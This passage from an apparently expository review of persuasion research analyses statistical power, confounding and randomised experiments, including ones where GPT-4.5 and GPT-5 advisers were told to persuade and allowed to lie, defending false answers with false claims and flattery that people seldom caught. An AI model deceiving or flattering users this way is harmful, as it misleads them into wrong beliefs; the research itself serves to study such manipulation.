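where n is the number of trials in each cell and the standard deviation is how much the shifts vary from person to person. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that variation. They found that the instruction to offer facts was 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.84 to 2.75, in a set of about 91,000 conversations. If they used the eight instructions about equally, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of 17 or 18 points, after allowing for people's initial views. With 18 points, the chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points is as follows:

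| Trials per cell | Standard error | 95% margin | Chance of detecting 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | ±7.1 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.5 | ±5.0 | 35% |
| 320 | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 80% |
| 640 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 98% |

A study with 100 trials per cell would miss the failure on statistics about two times in three. When it did detect the failure, it would overestimate its size, because only a measured difference of about 5 points or more would be statistically significant. Researchers commonly aim for an 80 per cent chance of detection, which here requires about 320 trials per cell, or about 5,100 for eight strategies. If shifts varied more, with a standard deviation of 25 points, each cell would need about 610 trials. These figures assume independent trials, so a study in which each reader judges several arguments may need more.

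A large collection of conversations can still contain few examples of a particular strategy. Jones and colleagues had 3,563 conversations, but appeals to authority appeared in only 6 per cent of them, or about 210. If half of those argued for true positions and half for false ones, each group would have about 105 conversations.

Showing that readers judge one strategy less accurately than another takes even more data. The difference between two truth advantages involves four cells, so detecting a 4-point gap takes about 640 trials per cell. That difference has to be tested directly, even when one advantage is significant and the other isn't. Jones and colleagues found a significant truth advantage for human persuaders and a smaller one for AI persuaders that fell just short of significance, but the difference between the two was well within the range expected by chance.

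### Many comparisons

Testing many strategies also produces false positives. Suppose a researcher tests eight strategies on which readers have no truth advantage, using the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the tests are independent, she has a 34 per cent chance of at least one false positive. If she measures four outcomes for each strategy, she runs 32 tests and should expect one or two.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, started from a list of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and correlated the more common ones with four outcomes. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they present the results as exploratory. This is a reasonable way to look for ideas, but any single correlation needs to be confirmed in a new study before anyone relies on it.

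The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For eight tests, this raises the number of trials needed per cell from about 320 to about 520. Jones and colleagues used a less strict correction, and an apparent link between asking about people's personal lives and persuading them was no longer statistically significant. Correction also makes real failures easier to miss, so a researcher with a limited budget may do better to choose two or three strategies in advance and test them properly.

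### When the model chooses its own strategy

Running many more trials won't help if the strategies were used in different kinds of conversation. A model that is free to choose its strategy will use mathematics on a probability question and something else on a question of fact, so comparing strategies partly means comparing topics. The choice also depends on the user. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, the models used mathematics and appeals to authority more often with people who disagreed at the start, and flattery more often with people who agreed. A simple count would therefore make authority look weak and flattery look strong, even if neither had any effect.

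To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues compared only conversations in which the person had disagreed at first, and they controlled for the person's initial confidence. Flattery was still associated with success. But a model may flatter someone because she has just come round to its view, so persuasion could have caused the flattery. They therefore also looked at the model's opening message alone, controlling for features of the person's first message such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high when the model's opening message contained flattery. This makes the reverse explanation less likely, though something unmeasured in the person's message could have both prompted the flattery and made her easier to persuade. They say that establishing a cause would take random assignment.

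*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) examines the general problem using a text-message crisis line. Counsellors say "you're welcome" after clients thank them, so the phrase will correlate with good outcomes, but that is no reason to train counsellors to say it more. The paper separates two sources of bias: some counsellors get easier clients than others, and all counsellors react to what their clients say.

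Zhang and colleagues used data from the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. Counsellors who typically had longer conversations also had more that ended properly, without the client dropping out. This is nearly true by definition, because a client who drops out cuts the conversation short. To remove the effect of counsellors reacting to clients, the researchers measured each counsellor's typical conversation length in half of the conversations and the endings in the other half, and most of the link disappeared. When they also compared only counsellors who worked the same shifts, the remaining link was no longer significant. Positive language had also looked helpful, but this was largely due to circumstances. Clients who were easier to help may also have drawn more cheerful replies.

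Zhang and colleagues also discuss looking only at the start of a conversation, which they regard as a partial remedy because it reduces the bias from reacting to the other person but doesn't remove it. The same limit applies to the result on opening flattery.

### What random assignment settles

If a researcher assigns strategies at random, each strategy gets, on average, the same topics and equally stubborn users. Any difference in belief between the strategies beyond chance is then an effect of the instruction she gave the model. To measure the truth advantage on each strategy, she must also randomize whether the model defends a true or a false position.

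She also has to keep every conversation in the analysis, including those in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models gave up defending a false answer in 8.0 per cent of conversations, but gave up defending a true one in only 1 of 1,467. They gave up more often when the user disagreed at the start. Dropping those conversations would therefore remove some of the most resistant users from the false-answer group and almost nobody from the true-answer group.

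Random assignment is less informative about why a strategy works. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, although they want to know the effect of some feature within them. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a feature from the effect of the feature itself. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to offer facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. People may have responded to the evidence, the number of claims, or an impression of expertise. The combined effect is the right one to measure if the question is how such an instruction affects the public. Testing whether readers misjudge statistics themselves requires texts that differ in little besides their statistics,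 and *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes a way to generate them.

A strategy may also be too broad a category. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* gives the example of a trial that assigns people to ride 30 miles a week on a bicycle path, where some ride on hills and others on the flat. If hills burn more energy, the trial has tested two treatments as if they were one. Similarly, "statistics" might include survey results, relative risks and misleading averages. The −4 in the invented example could be the average of −12 on relative risks and +4 on surveys, if the two were used equally often. A researcher could split the category further, but each new kind of statistic would need its own 640 or so trials, half with sound arguments and half with unsound ones.

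Transcripts are a poor guide to S and U, but they can show how often a model uses each strategy when none is assigned, which an experiment that assigns strategies at random can't. With w from transcripts of real use and S and U from an experiment, a researcher can estimate the truth advantage for the arguments people actually encounter. The estimate assumes that a strategy works as well when the model chooses it as when the researcher assigns it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* warns that this kind of assumption often fails. It would fail here, for example, if a model used statistics only with people who like numbers.

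## Experiments in which the advice is known to be right or wrong

To isolate the effect of an argument's truth, researchers have to choose at random when the adviser will be wrong. Jones and colleagues did this in three of their four experiments. They also varied how often the adviser had been right before and whether people learned the correct answer after each decision. This let them test whether people learn which advisers to trust, and whether people can tell a true answer from a false one when the adviser's record doesn't help them.

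### Five conversations with an adviser

The researchers prepared 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They wanted questions that people often get wrong. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. (It falls.) When 90 students tried the questions, they averaged 47 per cent correct, slightly worse than guessing.

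Each participant first answered all 30 questions alone and rated her confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. She then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered each one again. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the first two experiments, they covered two questions she had got right and two she had got wrong, all answered with great confidence. Depending on her group, the adviser defended the right answer on all four, on two or on none. In every group it agreed with her first answer twice and opposed it twice, so she couldn't judge it by how often they agreed.

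On the fifth question, the adviser always opposed the participant's first answer. In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about this question and were as likely to be right as wrong. The adviser was therefore wrong about half the time on this question, whether it had been right or wrong on all the earlier ones. The main measure was how often participants switched to the adviser's answer. For the first experiment, the researchers estimated from participants' stated confidence that about 40 per cent would have switched without hearing any argument, because they were close to guessing.

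The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Its instructions were to persuade people as effectively as it could, and they allowed it to lie. The participants' instructions included a warning that the adviser might not always be correct.

The table shows what percentage of people switched to the adviser's answer on the last question.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Adviser right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
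|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 | No | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

### Learning from feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation, and the adviser's record strongly affected whether they followed it. Nearly everyone followed the adviser that had always been right, and 61 per cent followed the one that had always been wrong. The adviser with the mixed record fell in between, although its lead over the always-wrong one could have been due to chance. Students had at first grown warier of the always-wrong adviser. When it disagreed with them, 56 per cent gave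 way in the first conversation but only 35 per cent did in the fourth. The figure rose again on the last question, probably because students were much less sure of their own answers.

It isn't clear how many people should have followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times. If a student starts with no idea how reliable it is, a standard formula (Laplace's rule of succession) gives it a one in six chance of being right next time, so she should keep her own answer. But suppose she has asked chatbots ten questions in the past and they got nine right. If she counts those answers too, the total is nine right out of fourteen, and she could put the adviser's chance at 64 per cent. This is a fairly weak defence of following it, because an adviser that is right nine times in ten has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting four questions in a row wrong, so she should suspect that this one is less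 reliable than the chatbots she used before.

The good record also led students to accept false advice. Of the 24 students whose previously always-right adviser defended a false answer on the last question, 96 per cent accepted it. Across all groups, 51 per cent of students answered the last question correctly before the conversation and 47 per cent after it.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback, and the adviser's record no longer affected how often students followed the advice. They followed the always-wrong adviser 89 per cent of the time and the always-right one 90 per cent. Their willingness to follow either adviser didn't change as the conversations went on. The researchers had expected people to pick up hints of unreliability without being told the answers, as participants had in some earlier studies of human advice.

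With 35 to 50 students in each group, the experiments could have missed a true difference of up to about 13 points. The rates were also so close to 100 that a good record could hardly have raised them. The researchers ran the two experiments at different times, so the students may have differed between them. A third experiment dealt with most of these problems.

### Talking confident people out of right answers

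In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback, and to have an adviser that had always been right or always been wrong. The last question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 out of 100 on average. On this question the adviser always argued for the false answer, so every switch was a mistake. The researchers estimated that fewer than 3 per cent of students would have switched by chance.

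Without feedback, 38 per cent gave up their right answer to an adviser that had always been right and 48 per cent to one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, 67 per cent gave it up to the adviser that had always been right and 21 per cent to the one that had always been wrong.

Feedback lowered acceptance of the false answer by 27 points if the adviser had always been wrong, and raised it by 29 points if the adviser had always been right. Believing a source that has been right four times is reasonable, but it made these students more likely to accept its first false claim than they would have been without feedback. Learning the adviser's record apparently didn't help students recognise a bad argument.

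About half the students had no conversation and instead saw a single message naming one answer as correct, with no reasons. Far fewer followed it (17 per cent overall, against 42 per cent for conversations), but with feedback they too took account of the adviser's record. The gap between a good and a bad record was 19 percentage points for these hints and 46 for conversations. However, a good record multiplied the odds of students following the advice by about five for hints and eight for conversations, and the main statistical test found no reliable difference between the two. People may simply learn whether an adviser's answer is a useful signal, much as they learn whether a barometer works. A second measure, how far people's confidence moved, gave weak evidence that the record mattered more in conversations.

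### People as advisers

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited adults in the United States online instead of students. Of the 386 participants, 263 answered questions and 123 acted as human advisers. Like the AI, the human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, whether or not they believed it. Everyone who answered questions got feedback. Their last question was again one on which they had been confident, but this time their answer was equally likely to have been right or wrong.

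GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83 per cent of people gave way to the AI and 50 per cent to a human. A good record also increased the AI's influence much more. People followed the AI 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

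One likely reason is that the human advisers explained right answers badly. They made a false statement in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they defended the right answer, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. One human adviser said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who heard that and then learned that the adviser had been right might reasonably put it down to luck. When advisers were always right, participants thought that the humans and the AI had made errors about equally often, but they rated the AI as more reliable, at 5.4 out of 7 against 4.3 for the humans.

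These results don't show that people trust AI more than they trust other people. The human advisers were amateurs, whereas someone with a physics question would normally ask a person who knows some physics. About half the time, the advisers were also defending an answer they had not chosen. The AI's messages were about four times as long as theirs, and message length was not randomized.

The experiment also tested whether a good record builds trust over time. On the last question, 90 per cent of people gave way to the always-right AI. That was not significantly more than the 83 per cent of people in the always-right and mixed groups combined who gave way in the first conversation. But the comparison was uneven, because most of the AI's answers in the first conversations were true, while only about half were in the last. A fairer, exploratory comparison used only the mixed group's first conversations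 as the baseline and found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent. A good record may therefore increase trust, but people trusted the AI a great deal from the start, and the larger changes came when feedback reduced that trust.

### When true answers had an advantage

An adviser with a perfect record has also been defending true answers, so most of the conversations can't show whether people were responding to the record or to the truth of the answer. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the truth advantage only in first conversations, before the adviser had a record, and in those last conversations where they had varied whether the adviser's answer was true. This left 677 conversations in which an AI opposed the participant's first answer. People switched 81 per cent of the time when the AI's answer was true and 71 per cent when it was false.

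In the signal detection terms used earlier, that is a sensitivity of about 0.32 and a bias of about −0.72. The reanalysis of ten datasets by Berger and colleagues gave a sensitivity of 0.43 and a bias of +0.63. Both groups discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice, but they differed greatly in how readily they took it. Part of that difference must come from the tasks and from how unsure people were, though a conversational adviser may also have contributed.

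The advantage averaged 10 points, but it grew with people's confidence in their first answer. The researchers estimated it from their model at about 1 point among people who were 50 per cent confident and about 17 points among those who were 90 per cent confident. It grew because, between those two levels of confidence, the chance of giving way fell from 82 to 60 per cent for people who had been right, but only from 83 to 77 per cent for people who had been wrong.

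In these experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, so feeling sure of an answer isn't a safe reason to trust it. A likelier explanation is that people who are confident and right often know something that exposes a false argument. They also need an argument to examine. In the early questions of Experiment 3, among students who got no feedback, conversations changed minds 81 per cent of the time for true answers and 48 per cent for false ones. One-line hints did so 25 per cent of the time for true answers and 32 per cent for false ones, so true answers had no advantage.

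The AI may also argue less well for answers it would not have given itself. The researchers can't separate this effect from the effect of truth, because the model's own answers to these questions were generally true. If this explains the advantage of true answers, the advantage would vanish on subjects where the model has learned something false. The results for human advisers are somewhat reassuring, because when they defended the truth, they did about equally well whether they had got the question right or wrong themselves (55 and 57 per cent). Human advisers did worst when defending a false answer they had themselves rejected, succeeding only 26 per cent of the time on last questions.

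Part of the AI's advantage came from 12 conversations in which it gave up on its assigned answer. Without them, the figures are 81 and 73 per cent, and the difference is just short of statistical significance, though excluding them introduces the bias described in the previous section. The link with confidence remains whether or not they are included.

People who rated themselves as more expert in a field got more of its questions right but were no better at resisting the adviser. In the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking did resist somewhat more.

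### Noticing errors and following anyway

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser on scales from 1 to 7. In Experiment 1, they gave the always-wrong adviser 2.5 for reliability and 5.6 for how often it had said something incorrect. Yet 61 per cent of them had just taken its advice, perhaps because they had no better source or because the argument itself persuaded them.

Even without feedback, students in Experiment 2 rated the always-wrong adviser at 4.0 for errors and the always-right one at 3.0. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they gave way 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. But on the last question they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The evidence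 that they noticed a difference between the advisers is suggestive at best, since students without feedback in Experiment 3 rated the two about equally for errors.

Participants also could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated honest mistakes (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) as about equally likely for the always-wrong adviser. Distinguishing the two matters outside the laboratory because someone who thinks an adviser is mistaken might ask it to check its work, which would help little if it were trying to mislead her.

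### What the advisers wrote

To see how the advisers argued, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.5, label all the conversations for 14 features, after comparing its labels with those of two human coders on a sample. AI advisers made at least one false statement in 94 per cent of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, and in 7 per cent of those in which they defended a true one. A participant who could check individual claims would therefore nearly always have found an error in an argument for a false answer, but the participants had only a few minutes and were told not to look anything up.

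When defending false answers, the AI advisers also used less mathematics and were more likely to acknowledge the participant's point before contradicting it. Either could serve as a warning sign, but both were too common in true arguments to be of much use on their own.

As the previous section described, flattery was associated with successful persuasion, but it is not essential. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still highly persuasive. Misleading statements, as distinct from false ones, were also associated with successful persuasion. The two human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so participants would probably have struggled to identify them during a conversation.

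### How far the results reach

Jones and colleagues assigned the adviser's record at random, and in Experiment 3 the feedback too, so the differences between those groups are good evidence of cause and effect. The finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. The adults in Experiment 4 all had feedback, so their results don't test that finding. Nobody can repeat the first three experiments exactly, because OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025.

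The participants earned nothing extra for being right, and they had five short conversations in one sitting. People who use the same assistant for months may learn how reliable it is in ways these experiments couldn't detect, for instance when a recipe fails or a colleague corrects them. The experiments compared perfect feedback with none, and most real feedback is somewhere in between.

The adviser's instructions are harder to assess. An ordinary assistant isn't usually trying to mislead anyone. It may express doubt or admit an error when a user objects, and it often agrees with the user, whereas this adviser always opposed the user on the last question. These differences could make the results too pessimistic. But someone defending a false answer on purpose has to invent support for it, so an honest error might be harder to spot. The closest everyday parallel is probably an assistant with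 its own interest, such as one a shop has set up to sell certain products.

The design also scores only the final choice between two answers, so it doesn't show whether a participant who switched believed all, some, or none of the adviser's reasons. Because the researchers didn't assign ways of arguing at random, the design can't show which ones people judge badly.

### Judging one answer at a time

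In an earlier study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and his colleagues asked 301 participants to each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants could not argue with the model and had no record of its accuracy to learn from. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

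The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia, to that answer being true. Users don't normally see this number, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78 (0.5 means guessing). People who had read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. By the same measure, the switching rates of 81 and 71 per cent in the conversations with AI advisers come to about 0.55. The two tasks have little in common, but people did only slightly better than chance on both.

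People also overestimated how often the answers were right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their stated probabilities missed the true success rate by about 29 percentage points on average (a calibration error of about 0.29), and the error was nearly the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The choice of questions may explain some of this overtrust. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the set had more hard questions than a random sample would, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. People whose trust suited an easier mix would therefore look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

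A second experiment compared long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short explanations (34 words), and answers given with only a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation). People seem to have treated length as a sign of knowledge.

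People also gave lower probabilities when the model's explanation used the words "not sure" than when it used "somewhat sure", and lower for "somewhat sure" than for "sure". The wording was initially unrelated to the model's internal confidence. When the researchers later kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match, calibration and discrimination were both better than with ordinary explanations. UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the findings included Steyvers's view that developers could train models to produce explanations whose wording matches their confidence. The experiment only simulated the effect, since no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

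Better judgement of the model also didn't produce better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's, and were no more accurate when the wording matched. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time.

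### After a run of confident errors

In the four conversation experiments, each adviser's accuracy stayed roughly the same until the last question, so the experiments could not show whether trust returns after an adviser improves. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. They said whether they thought the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won.

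For one group, the AI was right about 70 per cent of the time throughout, and its confidence figures were generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Another group saw ten questions of this kind, then five wrong answers with confidence figures of 70 per cent or more, then 45 more questions of the first kind. After the five errors, this group bet an average of about 5 cents, against 7 in the first group, and was correct 78 per cent of the time, rather than 89, in judging whether the AI was right. A run of right answers with low confidence figures had a smaller effect.

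Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. But a participant who was certain that an answer was wrong could also bet the full 10 cents, so a low bet means that she was unsure whether to believe the AI. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five judged the AI correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people who had seen none. Their accuracy had nearly recovered, but they were still less confident in their judgments, betting 5.3 cents when the group that had seen no confident errors bet 6.8.

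When the AI made confident mistakes in only one subject, either mathematics or trivia, average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spillover is reasonable, since the same program answered questions in both subjects, but people who bet less on the other subject benefited less from the AI's good answers there.

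## Experiments that vary how a wrong answer is explained

Jones and colleagues controlled which answer their AI advisers defended, but not how they argued for it. To find out how much the manner of an explanation matters, researchers have to control that too. Fan, Zhang and Yuan did so in *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of 205 people from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

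Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, then said whether they had based the rating on the explanation, their own confidence about the answer, or their view of AI models in general.

The explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and format. Each used one of seven modes of reasoning, such as going step by step or drawing an analogy. The evidence was citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or only a general rationale. The tone was neutral, flattering or sympathetic, and the format was plain prose or text with visual aids such as bullet points and tables. The researchers treat each of the 126 combinations (7 × 3 × 3 × 2) as a strategy.

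### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan and colleagues measure the effect of a strategy with this formula:

trust miscalibration gap = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in right answers

The gap is trust in wrong answers minus trust in right ones, the reverse of the simple measure of discrimination described earlier, so good judgement makes it negative. A reader who gives right answers a 6 and wrong answers a 2 has a gap of −4. A reader who gives every answer a 4 has a gap of 0, and a positive gap means trusting wrong answers more than right ones. The name is a little unfortunate, because a gap of zero sounds like perfect calibration but means that trust doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Fan and colleagues describe their main result as a positive gap, although their figures give a slightly negative one.

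The table shows the average ratings. The overall averages and the figure for right answers to medium questions are calculated from other results in the paper.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.43 | 4.80 | −0.37 |
| Resting on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Resting on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Resting on view of AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
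| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

People based about 65 per cent of their ratings on the explanation, and in those the gap between right and wrong answers could easily have been due to chance. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when they relied on their own knowledge. Across all ratings, the gap was −0.37, which corresponds to an area under the curve of roughly 0.56 if the ratings were normally distributed, close to the 0.55 for the conversations with AI advisers.

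The gap also varied by subject. It was −1.29 in politics and history, −1.12 in social sciences and law, and −1.03 in mathematics and logic, but about zero in physics and engineering. It was +0.34 in medicine and biology and +0.51 in business, so people trusted the wrong answers more in those subjects. Each figure is based on at least 160 ratings of right answers and 820 of wrong ones, which is enough to rule out chance as the main reason for such large differences. The differences may still depend on which questions the researchers used.

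Trust fell by only about 0.2 points over the 40 questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Fan and colleagues also report that trust dropped steeply after a long run of "detected" errors, but they counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection. People who give ten low ratings in a row probably tend to give low ratings anyway, so the drop doesn't show that detecting errors made anyone more careful.

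### Who is left when ratings are sorted by reason

The study's most striking number, the gap of −0.06, comes from a selected group of ratings. Participants chose a reason for their rating after they had seen the answer and the explanation. Those who already knew that the answer was wrong would tend to choose the option about being confident, regardless of the explanation, so their low ratings would count under knowledge. The ratings left under "explanation" therefore come mostly from people who didn't know the answer. The explanation gave them almost no help in telling right from wrong. That finding is important, but it doesn't show that reading explanations made them worse judges, or that readers in general have a gap near zero.

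People's sense that they knew the answer was not always reliable either. Those who said they were confident still rated wrong answers 4.47 on average, above the scale's midpoint, so many of them must have been confident of something false.

Fan and colleagues interpret the rating as trust in the answer, but the survey asked how much people trusted the explanation. In the paper's sample question, the AI wrongly answers that the epiglottis moves up to keep food out of the larynx, when in fact it folds down. But the explanation correctly compares the epiglottis to a lid that covers the airway, and it cites a real physiology textbook. A reader who knew anatomy could reject the answer and still reasonably give the explanation a 4.

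Before the study began, the researchers removed the explanations that an automatic judge rated least trustworthy and those that contained obvious fabrications. Since wrong answers are generally harder to explain well, this filter probably removed more explanations of wrong answers than of right ones and narrowed the gap between the two. That is reasonable for a study of what a careful deceiver could achieve, because such a deceiver would also discard weak explanations. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake doesn't check whether its explanation looks convincing, so readers might catch more of its errors.

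Fan and colleagues list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. But by the study's own measure, participants who said at the start that they strongly trusted AI distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those with less initial trust. Their trust ratings were 5.78 for right answers and 4.61 for wrong ones, a gap of −1.17. However, this group contributed only 185 ratings, about as many as five people would give, which is too few to support either conclusion with confidence.

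### Does any strategy stand out?

Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong answers keep people's trust best when the explanation resembles an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suits the subject. In their ranking of strategies by gap, the top two (0.91 and 0.86) both combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone.

The 205 participants rated about 6,150 wrong answers and 2,050 right ones. If the 126 strategies shared these equally, each had about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of right ones. The paper gives variances of around 3.6 for ratings of wrong answers and 2.8 for ratings of right ones, so the standard error of one strategy's gap is

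√(3.6 ÷ 49 + 2.8 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.50

If all 126 strategies had the same true gap of −0.37, chance would still spread out the measured gaps, and the largest would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value, at roughly +0.93. The winning strategy's measured gap was +0.91, which by this calculation is about what we would expect if the choice of strategy made no difference.

The calculation assumes that the researchers compared each strategy's wrong answers with right answers explained in the same way. If they compared them with all the right answers together, the standard error falls to about 0.27 and the largest gap due to chance to about +0.34, well below 0.91. It is unclear from the paper which comparison they made. The formula compares a strategy with an explanation that uses no strategy, but according to the description of the experiment, right and wrong answers were explained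 with the same templates.

The ranking shows other signs of noise. The researchers used equations and proofs only for mathematics and logic, which had 826 usable ratings of wrong answers and 162 of right ones. The 42 strategies with equations or proofs therefore averaged at most about 20 ratings of wrong answers and 4 of right ones each. These strategies take up all of the bottom ten places and half of the top ten, as one would expect of the smallest groups, whose results vary most by chance. A neutral tone appears in six of the top ten strategies and six of the bottom ten.

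The broader comparisons are more reliable because they combine many strategies. In nearly every subject, explanations with citations or statistics earned more trust than those with only a general rationale, and a neutral tone usually earned more than flattery or sympathy. But these results don't show whether the gap between trust in right and wrong answers changed. If citations raise trust in both by the same amount, they change people's bias but not their discrimination between the two.

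Participants also had little opportunity to check the citations. The survey warned anyone who left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left it more than five times. So the experiment tested how citations affect people who can't easily check them. Readers who can might find a citation the easiest part of a false explanation to expose.

### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

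Every answer in that study came with an explanation, so the study couldn't show what an explanation adds. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared AI verdicts with and without reasons. The 1,192 American participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after seeing an AI's verdict. About half the participants judged news headlines and the others judged trivia. In each group, about half saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the rest also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were wrong.

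Danry and colleagues estimate that a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Because they assigned explanations at random, this is good evidence that explaining a wrong verdict makes it more persuasive.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Danry and colleagues compared deceptive explanations with honest ones by measuring how far each moved people's ratings. The deceptive ones moved ratings 0.40 points further on true headlines and 0.29 further on false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. It also favours deception, because people often lean the right way to begin with and so have more room to move the wrong way. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4 on a scale of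 1 to 5, and always moves halfway towards the end of the scale that the AI supports. An honest explanation moves her 0.5 points, to 4.5, while a deceptive one moves her 1.5 points, to 2.5, even though she gives both the same weight.

The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. On false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations raised belief 0.35 points less than valid ones. This is one of the few signs in these studies that readers respond to the quality of the reasoning. But on true headlines, where the deceptive explanation argued that the headline was false, invalid explanations were not significantly less persuasive.

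The result for false headlines is also less certain than it looks. There were only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each. The researchers didn't assign validity at random, so the invalid explanations may have been less convincing for other reasons. They also treated each rating as independent evidence, although hundreds of people rated the same few texts.

People who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations of headlines. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Reported trust in the AI was related to how far people followed verdicts given without an explanation, but not to the extra effect of adding one, which suggests that the reasons themselves had some persuasive effect.

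One of the trivia items printed in the paper is mislabelled. The researchers labelled the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

### Explaining errors that nobody planted

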